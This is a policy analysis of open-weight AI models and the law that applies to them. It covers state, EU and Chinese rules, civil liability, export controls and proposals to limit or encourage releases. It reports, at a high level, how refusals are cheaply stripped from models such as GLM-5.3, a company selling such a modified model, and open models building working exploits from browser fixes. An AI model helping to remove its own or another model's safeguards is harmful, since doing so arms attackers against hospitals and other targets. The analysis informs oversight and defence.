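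Unlike a search engine, a model can encourage its user. Samuel Hunter, the terrorism researcher, worries more about this than about the information models provide. Some modified models gave cheerful replies to talk of building a bomb, and he fears the effect on a person with no other social contact. A model can also write working attack software for a person who could not write it alone. The comparison with search engines is therefore weakest for programming and other skilled work, where recent models have improved most.

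Closed models are a tougher comparison, because they are more capable and people misuse them too. Michigan Public notes that people have used popular chatbots with guardrails to plan mass violence. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* refers to the revelation in September 2026 that someone had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. But the provider of a closed model can try to stop such misuse. Anthropic screens requests to Claude for hacking and biological risks and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

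Closed models had this hacking ability before open-weight models did. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. GLM-5.3's six out of six doesn't show that it is better at hacking, because Epoch counted whole releases. A release can contain several fixes, and an attacker needs a working attack from only one of them. Anthropic also found that its public models could build such attacks with their safeguards turned off, though fewer than Mythos Preview.

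GLM-5.3 therefore expanded access to cyber capabilities more than it expanded the capabilities themselves. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview and put filters around its public models, but anyone could download GLM-5.3 or pay a host to run it. Fasano and colleagues conclude that its lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". They work for a competitor, but Epoch's results support their conclusion, at least for attackers who could not get past the safeguards on closed models. Other attackers gained less from GLM-5.3.

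Defenders can use the same model, so a larger supply of attacks doesn't show who benefits overall, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about that. They advise developers to keep fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship, and to deliver them faster. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 produced its attacks in under two days.

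## Which developers current law reaches

American AI laws mostly require developers of very large models to publish documents and report serious incidents. None of the state laws in force or about to take effect requires developers to train refusals into a model or forbids anyone else to remove them. Whether these laws and the European Union's apply to a developer depends partly on training compute, and many open-weight models fall below the American threshold. People harmed by someone using a released model could also sue its developer under older law, but no court appears to have decided such a case.

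### California, New York and Illinois

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has covered any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights is deployment.

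Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments of each model.

The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. If a criminal directs a modified model throughout an attack on a hospital, the attack might fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

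The duty to report incidents is also poorly suited to open-weight models. One kind of reportable incident is an unauthorised change to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. But most open licences authorise changes, so removing a model's refusals would not normally count. If a modified copy caused a catastrophe, the developer would still have to report it within 15 days of discovering it, but might not find out that the attacker had used its model.

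The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that does not file its required reports breaks the law but faces no fine under the act. Even the maximum fine is very little for the largest companies, since Anthropic spent $1 million on computing about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the official text of SB 315, also defines catastrophic risk the same way California's law does.

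| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |

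Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the legislature sharply cut the fines from the $10 million and $30 million first planned, and made "large" depend on revenue instead of compute. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at accredited New York universities. Large developers must also file an ownership statement, renew it every two years and help pay for the office that enforces the law. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) puts the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day.

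The audits are Illinois's main addition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors must meet competence standards and have no conflicts of interest. However, they check whether a company follows a framework that the company itself wrote.

None of these laws covers someone who removes refusals from another company's model. Under the California and New York definitions, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute. The $1,200 reported for stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards would buy about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the rental prices used earlier, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Abliteration,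 which sells access to its modified GLM-5.3, therefore seems not to have to report to any of the three states.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, including by offering the weights for download, wherever the developer is based. The developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

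A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify as open-source if it limits the model to non-commercial use or requires some commercial users to get a separate licence. The plain MIT licence would qualify, but Kimi K3's probably would not, because it requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot.

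The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of business users.

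Of these rules, the duty to reduce systemic risks comes closest to requiring developers to make refusals hard to remove. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which their safeguards should withstand fine-tuning attacks and suit the way they release the model. Taken literally, that is a demanding standard for downloadable weights, since no known method keeps a determined user from removing refusals. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

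Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* compares New York's fines with the EU's maximum of 7% of global revenue, which applies to banned uses of AI. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, which would stop new official downloads but not remove existing copies.

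The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly delays the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The proposal did not change the 10²⁵ threshold or the open-source exemption.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses at least about a third as much compute as the original training. For K3, that much compute would cost about $14 million if Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, while removing refusals costs thousands of times less.

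### Which models pass the thresholds

The formula for training compute shows how many tokens a model of a given size needs to reach each threshold.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | Training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP (US states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 520 trillion |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 450 trillion |
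| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | 40 trillion | 400 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and Moonshot trained K2.5 on about 30 trillion, so both models are below the EU and American compute thresholds. If Moonshot also trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, the training took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is almost twice the EU threshold but less than a fifth of the American one.

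The laws also count post-training compute, so Kimi K3.1 Pro would pass the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold if Moonshot had used another 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP after pre-training K3. At the 5% to 20% utilisation assumed earlier for reinforcement learning, that would have cost roughly $230 million to $910 million. Moonshot's entire research compute probably costs $190 million to $440 million a year, so K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight model in the world, is very likely below the threshold in all three states.

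A compute threshold can therefore miss capable models. K2.5 scored less than two points below GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index with about a tenth of the compute, if the outside estimate of GPT-5's compute is right. That estimate would also put GPT-5 below 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below that level too, according to Kaplan. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of a larger model, but California's act would not require a report on each of the smaller ones.

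The problem also grows with time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then in about 15 months developers could use 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, and every year after that.

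An advantage of using compute as the test is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows in advance how good a model will be at hacking. SB 53 directs the department to consider whether developers can predict their status and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold based on test results would make status harder to predict, but it would cover efficient models that a compute threshold misses.

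### China's rules for public services

China's main rules on generative AI, the interim measures that took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Their models must conform to "core socialist values", and a company whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, allow fines.

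The measures exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Moonshot's chatbot is clearly a public service there, but weights posted on Hugging Face do not appear to be one. A company that downloaded K3 and offered a chatbot built on it to the public in mainland China would itself have to comply. The measures therefore seem to cover running a model for the Chinese public but not publishing its weights.

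Chinese rules can affect the published weights indirectly, because a developer that serves the same model in China must first train it to comply with them. That probably explains the political slant CAISI found in Kimi K2 Thinking.

China may soon regulate the models more directly. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that China is considering restrictions on its own top models. The country's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such standards could cover the decision to publish weights, but the plan is not binding.

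### Voluntary testing by the US government

Illinois will accept compliance with equivalent federal rules in place of some of its own, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. But so far the federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

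The order measures ability instead of compute, so it could cover an efficient model like K3.1 Pro. But it sets no penalty for developers who stay out, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

The order itself does not distinguish between open and closed models. The exemption for open-weight models comes from the framework officials wrote to carry out the order. The White House has not published the framework, and accounts of it rely on people who attended briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. According to the article, nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. During the review, companies are supposed to keep a model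 in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and log who uses it.

Officials were already reconsidering the exemption for open models when they presented the framework on 4 August, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the framework could cover open models once they reached the frontier. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted it published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

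Leaving open-weight models out of pre-release testing makes little sense as a safety measure, because such testing is most useful for a model that its developer cannot withdraw. But including American open-weight models would not solve the problem of Chinese ones. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government can test those models without their developers' help once the weights are released, but by then anyone else can get them too.

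The order directs federal prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The criminal laws against such break-ins apply to the attacker, whatever model the attacker used.

### Suing the developer of a misused model

Developers are also subject to ordinary civil law, however much compute they use. The California and New York acts leave existing claims in place. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits based on a breach of the new acts, but a victim could still sue for negligence or for harm from a defective product. A licence that disclaims all liability gives a developer little protection against a victim who never agreed to it.

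In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and as a result caused harm that the law compensates. Suppose a criminal uses a modified GLM-5.3 to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The family could argue that Z.ai knew how easily people remove refusals but still published a model trained to find security flaws. They could point to OpenAI, which tested gpt-oss before release by training a copy for misuse, as an example of a careful developer.

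Z.ai would answer that someone else removed the refusals and a criminal then chose to attack. American courts often hold that a third party's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, but they may not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The family would also have to show that the attack would not have happened without GLM-5.3. That is hard when the attacker could have used another model, and an attacker who ran the model privately may have left no record of which one they used. If the attack had caused only financial losses, many American courts would reject the negligence claim for that reason alone.

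Product liability can apply to a defective product even if the developer was careful. Courts have not resolved whether a model counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle. That case concerned an app that the company ran itself, so it offers little guidance on liability for weights that other people have changed.

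Older cases about altered machines are a closer comparison. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court ruled that the manufacturer was not liable for a defective design, because the employer had substantially altered a machine that was safe when sold. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), someone had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The same court held that a manufacturer can still have a duty to warn about dangers from foreseeable changes.

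Removing a model's refusals resembles removing a machine's safety gate, so *Robinson* would help a developer. But the manufacturer in *Robinson* had sold a machine with a working gate. If simple techniques get around GLM-5.3's original refusals as often as Anthropic's researchers found, a victim could argue that the model was defective before anyone altered it. A warning would do little, since the person who removes the refusals already knows what they prevent.

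The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover K3.1 Pro. It explicitly treats software as a product. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it is liable as a manufacturer. A third party's act does not by itself reduce the liability of a manufacturer whose product was defective. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That probably protects a hobbyist, but courts will have to decide whether it protects a company that gives away weights to attract paying customers.

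A victim who sues a foreign developer faces two more difficulties. First, an American court needs jurisdiction, which generally requires that the developer directed business at the state where the court sits. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court threw out a New Jersey worker's case against a British manufacturer because the company had not targeted the state, even though its machine had injured him there. Selling API access to customers in a state is better evidence of targeting than uploading files that anyone in the world can download. Second, a victim who wins still has to collect the money. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments, and Chinese courts have enforced American ones only in some cases.

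Without a ruling on a modified open-weight model, developers have to guess how courts will combine these rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) proposed to shield frontier developers from some claims if they met certain conditions, which suggests at least some legislators take the possibility of liability seriously.

### How exposure differs

| | State AI laws | EU AI Act | Civil claims |
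|---|---|---|---|
| Listed US company | Full duties if it has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Duties for its models; fines of up to 3% of revenue | Easy to sue and able to pay |
| Small US start-up | The short report and incident reports if it has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, with no fine for skipping them in California or New York | Same duties; fines of up to €15 million | Easy to sue, but may be unable to pay |
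| Chinese laboratory | Probably none for a model like K3 | Same duties, but fines are hard to collect without assets in Europe | Hard to sue, and harder to collect from |
| Anonymous modifier | None | Usually none | Closest to the harm, but hard to find |

A large listed company has the most to lose. Meta had about $200 billion in revenue in 2025, so an EU fine of 3% of revenue would be about $6 billion, far more than the American state fines. Its shareholders could also sue if it misled them about a model's safety.

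A €15 million fine can burden a small company more than a large one. It would take about a sixth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, which was $105 million. A lawsuit could bankrupt a start-up, but victims' lawyers have less reason to sue a company that cannot pay, so a start-up may worry less about a very large claim than Meta would.

Some Chinese laboratories are easier to reach under current law than others. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, it runs data centres in the United States, and its revenue is far above $500 million. It would count as a large frontier developer in all three states if it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Moonshot has fewer such ties, but it sells its service abroad and would not want to lose those customers.

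Anonymous modifiers face the least legal risk in practice. Removing a model's refusals may breach its licence, but the original developer would have to identify the modifier and decide that suing was worth the trouble. A court can order Hugging Face to hand over account details, but this helps only if the details are real.

Abliteration gave up that protection by becoming a company. It has an address in California, sells to customers, and removed the refusals itself, so a victim of an attack made with its service would find Abliteration much easier to sue than Z.ai. It also controls the servers, and a court could ask why it did not monitor how customers used them.

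## Proposals to limit or protect open releases

No American law now requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Several draft bills in Congress would give officials some power to stop a release. Other proposals target the companies that host published models, or reward American developers for publishing more. A ban on publishing works only if it takes effect before the first download. Congress also cannot easily control the Beijing company behind the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

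### Powers to stop a release

| Proposal | Status | Effect on a release | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text | Government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge this in court | Models with the most advanced capabilities |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Discussion draft of December 2026 | Emergency authority to stop a dangerous model | Frontier models |
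| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October 2026, with a revision promised | Government could block a model that risked catastrophic harm | Depends on the size and cause of the possible harm |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Introduced in 2025 | Government testing before release | Developers above a compute threshold |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Disclosure and outside audits | Frontier developers |

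The Senate draft would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, cites two Senate aides who said the duty would make companies responsible for designing safe products. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies were doing so.

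The effect on an open-weight developer depends on whether reasonable steps include planning for the removal of refusals. Removing refusals from GLM-5.3 reportedly cost about $1,200, so a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable. If such planning is required, the developer would have to filter the training data, show that the model is not dangerous even without refusals, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, or withhold the weights.

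The power to block releases would also work differently for open-weight models. Officials can order a company to switch off a closed model after something goes wrong, but they would have to decide whether to block an open-weight model before publication, using test results alone. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators disagree about who should run those tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. Cruz has described the talks as about biological or nuclear threats, which leaves out hacking, where the evidence on open-weight models is strongest.

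Which developers the draft covers may be a bigger problem than the powers it grants. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models have the most advanced capabilities. K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed model. If the law covers only the leaders, it will miss downloadable models that reach a dangerous level of ability, because by then the leaders will have advanced and the definition will cover only their newer models.

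Anthropic's draft avoids this by using a fixed level of harm. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), citing Politico, reports thresholds of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, which are nearly the same as those in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. A cyberattack can do that much damage; the White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack cost about $10 billion. But it would be hard to prove before release that a particular model poses such a risk.

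Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim thinks the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the text after similar complaints from safety advocates.

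The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to requiring a licence. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market. The bill's text on congress.wiki also requires the programme to propose ways of managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The state laws use the same threshold, so the bill would probably not cover K3 either.

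The Great American AI Act would affect a developer's decision to publish a model less than a veto over releases would. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes duties to disclose information about frontier models, obtain a third-party audit and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. An auditor could embarrass a developer that had ignored tampering, but could not block the release.

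### The SAFE AI Act and modified versions

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. Targeted News Service carries Beyer's announcement of the discussion draft, dated 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, with civil penalties for violations. Maloy adds that outsiders would check the companies' work. The act would let states pass stricter laws, whereas the Senate draft would override state laws.

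Critics say the act would require permission to publish a model and make developers liable for versions that others modify later. The sponsors' announcement of the outline mentions neither, though it is too short to rule them out. It does mention "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This power is narrower than a permission requirement, because a developer could publish unless officials intervened. It would be of little use against an open-weight model if officials noticed the danger only after publication, because they could order American hosts to stop running the model but downloaded copies would remain.

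California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy of its model unless someone had spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the fine-tuning. Removing refusals costs thousands of times less, so a developer would have had to take reasonable care over nearly every modified version of its model, including those made by strangers.

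Holding developers responsible for modified versions of their models puts the duty on the only party that can act before the weights spread. It also makes developers answer for people they cannot identify or supervise, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise against publishing. Holding the modifier responsible seems fairer, but modifiers are often anonymous. A compromise would make the developer responsible for easy, predictable changes, such as removing refusals, and the modifier responsible for adding new abilities.

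### Civil and criminal liability

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports on a bipartisan push by senators to make both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse. The senators argue that liability would give companies more reason to combat cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, among other harms.

Civil liability puts a price on the risk of releasing weights. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion for harm caused by a modified copy of its model. The expected cost is $10 million a year, which is about 10% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue but only 0.005% of Meta's. The developer would compare that cost with what it gains from publishing. A small American company might stop releasing weights or be unable to buy insurance. Z.ai would face the same cost only if the victim could collect damages in China.

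The effect of criminal liability would depend on what a prosecutor had to prove about the defendant's state of mind. A user who attacks a hospital intends harm, while a developer usually knows that somebody will remove the model's refusals, but not who will do it or why. If that knowledge were enough for a conviction, few American companies would risk publishing a capable model. If the law required an intention to help with a crime, it would affect almost no developers, though it might reach a seller who advertised to criminals.

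### Export controls on weights

Export controls can be powerful while a model's weights are still on one company's servers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for all customers worldwide.

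Publishing weights makes them available to foreigners, so applying the same directive to an unpublished open-weight model would in effect ban developers in the United States from publishing it without permission. A January 2025 rule went further, covering some closed weights trained abroad with American-designed chips, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply.

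Courts might strike down a requirement to get a licence before publishing model weights. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring an export licence to publish encryption source code violated the right to free speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. A judge might treat weights differently from source code, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody reads trillions of weights.

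Export controls on weights fail after publication because American export rules generally exclude information that is already freely available to the public, and because a ban could not retrieve the copies. Khawam argues that controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints". Some obvious candidates are resources that do not come with the download. A user needs chips to run a large model, and usually a company to host it. The developer needs more chips to train the next version, and perhaps access to a closed model to distil from. Controls on these would slow or limit a model's use, but would not make its weights secret again.

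### Duties on hubs, hosts and cloud providers

Hubs that distribute the files, such as Hugging Face, could remove modified models or test new uploads with a few dozen harmful requests. Testing small models this way would cost little. Either measure would have some effect, since a few accounts handle much of the distribution. But people who advertise their models as "uncensored" would stop using the word, and others would move to file-sharing networks, as happened with LLaMA in 2023. Alibaba also runs a hub, ModelScope, outside American control.

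A narrower rule would ban models made for a particular crime. In 2025 the British government proposed making it an offence to create, possess or distribute AI models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison. This would give hubs a clear reason to delete such models without affecting general-purpose modified models. The same approach would not help with hacking, because attackers and defenders use the same models.

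For the largest models, hosts are a more promising target for regulation, because nearly everyone who uses K3 relies on a company that can see their requests. When Epoch AI built its Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3 on paid services, no provider intervened. A duty to monitor for such work, or to check who the customer is, would help in such cases and would also apply to Abliteration.

A customer could bypass the host by renting chips and loading the weights. The rent for K3 would deter an amateur but not a government or a rich criminal group. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs. But removing refusals or running a finished model uses far too little compute to look like a large training run. A host abroad could also ignore American requirements.

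Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, recommends starting with voluntary standards for cloud providers, coding platforms and other companies that put Chinese models in their products. The standards would measure how easily a model can be jailbroken or hijacked, and whether it contains hidden backdoors or repeats an adversary's propaganda. Buyers and auditors would start asking for them, and government contracts could later require them, as happened with a federal standard for protecting sensitive information.

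Testing of open-weight models could be improved. Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, and it now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly. Just Security estimates that regular government testing by CAISI would cost $60 million a year, which Anthropic spends on computing in about 13 hours. Testing works equally well for foreign models, though it would not stop a release.

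### Bans and sanctions on Chinese developers

Just Security opposes an immediate ban on Chinese models because copies already on American servers would remain and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary. It proposes restrictions based on test results, imposed through a Commerce Department programme that deals with risky foreign technology. The programme could bar American companies from hosting certain Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese services.

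In June 2024 Commerce used the programme to prohibit the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it used the programme to restrict a whole category of products, connected cars with Chinese or Russian technology. A ban on one developer's models would be easy to write, but another company could evade it by releasing a lightly retrained copy under its own name. A rule for a whole category would be harder to evade but would affect many more harmless uses.

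Both would rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the president restrict "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exception when they halted restrictions on TikTok in 2020. No court appears to have decided whether the exception covers model weights. Congress could avoid the question by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024.

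Sanctions for distillation would punish the developer directly. According to Just Security, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned that he may sanction Chinese companies that distil American models. If he put Moonshot on the main sanctions list, American companies generally could not do business with it. Large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell K3 as a service, so they would have to drop the model even without a ban on hosting it. Moonshot could avoid this by switching to a plain MIT licence, but it would lose the fees.

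Sanctions seem less likely to affect the quality of the next Chinese model if Lambert is right that distillation contributed little to K3. The government has not published its evidence that Moonshot distilled Fable 5. Just Security also suggests closing routes to smuggled chips and foreign data centres, which Chinese developers would find harder to replace than distillation.

A ban on hosting Chinese models would end Abliteration's GLM-5.3 service, at least in the United States. But Abliteration could then remove the refusals from Amazon's Ergo or Meta's Muse Spark Open and sell those instead. Limits based on a model's country of origin address censorship, spying and competition with China better than they address the missing refusals.

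### The case for open releases

Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter in July 2026 in favour of open-weight models. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) summarises the letter's argument that such models widen access, increase competition, give users more control and can improve security, so governments should address specific risks and avoid sweeping restrictions. Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells chips to people who run these models.

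Anthropic's June shutdown of Fable 5 supports the argument that open weights give users more control. Customers lost access overnight because of an order addressed to somebody else, while a hospital with a downloaded model could have kept using it. Open weights also help with privacy and research, but because downloaded copies can't be withdrawn, a criminal could also keep using a modified one.

Slater objects that many safety bills assume one company controls a product from development to use. For example, a duty to shut a model down makes no sense for copies on other people's computers. Open-source developers have persuaded California lawmakers to fix such mismatches while keeping the safety goals, though Slater notes that this took technical and legal expertise.

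In *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, Bolt (2026) makes the stronger charge that large AI companies want federal rules that would limit open-source competitors. These companies have a motive, because hosted open-weight models are cheaper than theirs. Masnick (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were missing from the original letter. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence drew news coverage, but Anthropic did not. In Masnick's view, Anthropic says it opposes a ban on open weights but supports limits on what makes them useful.

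The charge fits some proposals much better than others. Requiring developers to get a licence before publishing a model, or making them liable for changes strangers make to it, would hurt open developers most and leave closed ones with fewer rivals. The Senate draft would mainly burden Google, Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. Critics complained that Anthropic's own bill was too weak, which would protect the company from regulators more than from competitors such as Moonshot. Advocacy groups with no model to sell also want binding rules. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and others asked the Senate for safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits.

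The most developed proposal to encourage releases is the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). Large AI companies are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation without being accused of collusion. Under the proposal, Congress would grant it only if the companies promised to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American models, and competition between hosts would keep prices close to the cost of computing.

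The bargain would make companies that now keep their weights private more willing to publish them, but they could avoid it by not claiming the protection, or meet its terms by releasing a mediocre model. To replace K3.1 Pro, an American model would have to be less than about three months behind the frontier, and closed developers earn the most from models that new. The risk evaluation would also have to assume that someone will remove the model's refusals. If it tested only the model as released, the scheme would regularly supply strong models for others to modify in this way.

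### Whether American limits would only restrain Americans

The main objection to limiting releases is that cautious American companies would obey while foreign ones carried on. Raschka's lags can be used to test this roughly. They are 93 days for K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo, the best American open-weight model. If every American developer had stopped publishing, K3.1 Pro would still have been the best downloadable model, so the lag would have stayed at 93 days. If Moonshot had stopped, the lag would have grown by 84 days, to 177.

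The objection is therefore largely right about a purely American ban at present. Such a ban would also push more users towards Chinese models, and Just Security cites a CrowdStrike finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote severely flawed code up to 50% more often when a prompt touched on politically sensitive subjects. The objection would be weaker if an American company chose to publish a model stronger than Moonshot's best, as Meta had the option to do with Muse Spark 1.3. A law that blocked such a release could delay the spread of the model's abilities, at least until a Chinese developer caught up.

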